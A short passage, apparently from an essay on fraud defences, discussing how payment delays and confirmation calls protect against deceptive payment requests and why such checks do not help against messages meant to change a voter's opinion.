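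The delay has to apply to every request of a given kind. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold some payments for up to an extra 72 hours, but only if they have reason to suspect fraud. An attacker who has rehearsed until his request looks routine may never trigger such a hold. A delay also does little to correct a false belief. If Helen thinks the supplier has changed its account, she will still think so tomorrow unless somebody rings the supplier.

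These checks work best for payments, passwords and contracts, where the target must take a specific action and someone can confirm the facts. A phone call would only confirm a true message sent at a well-chosen moment, so only a delay would help. The checks don't apply to a voter reading a message chosen to change her opinion, because there is no transaction to delay or supplier to call.
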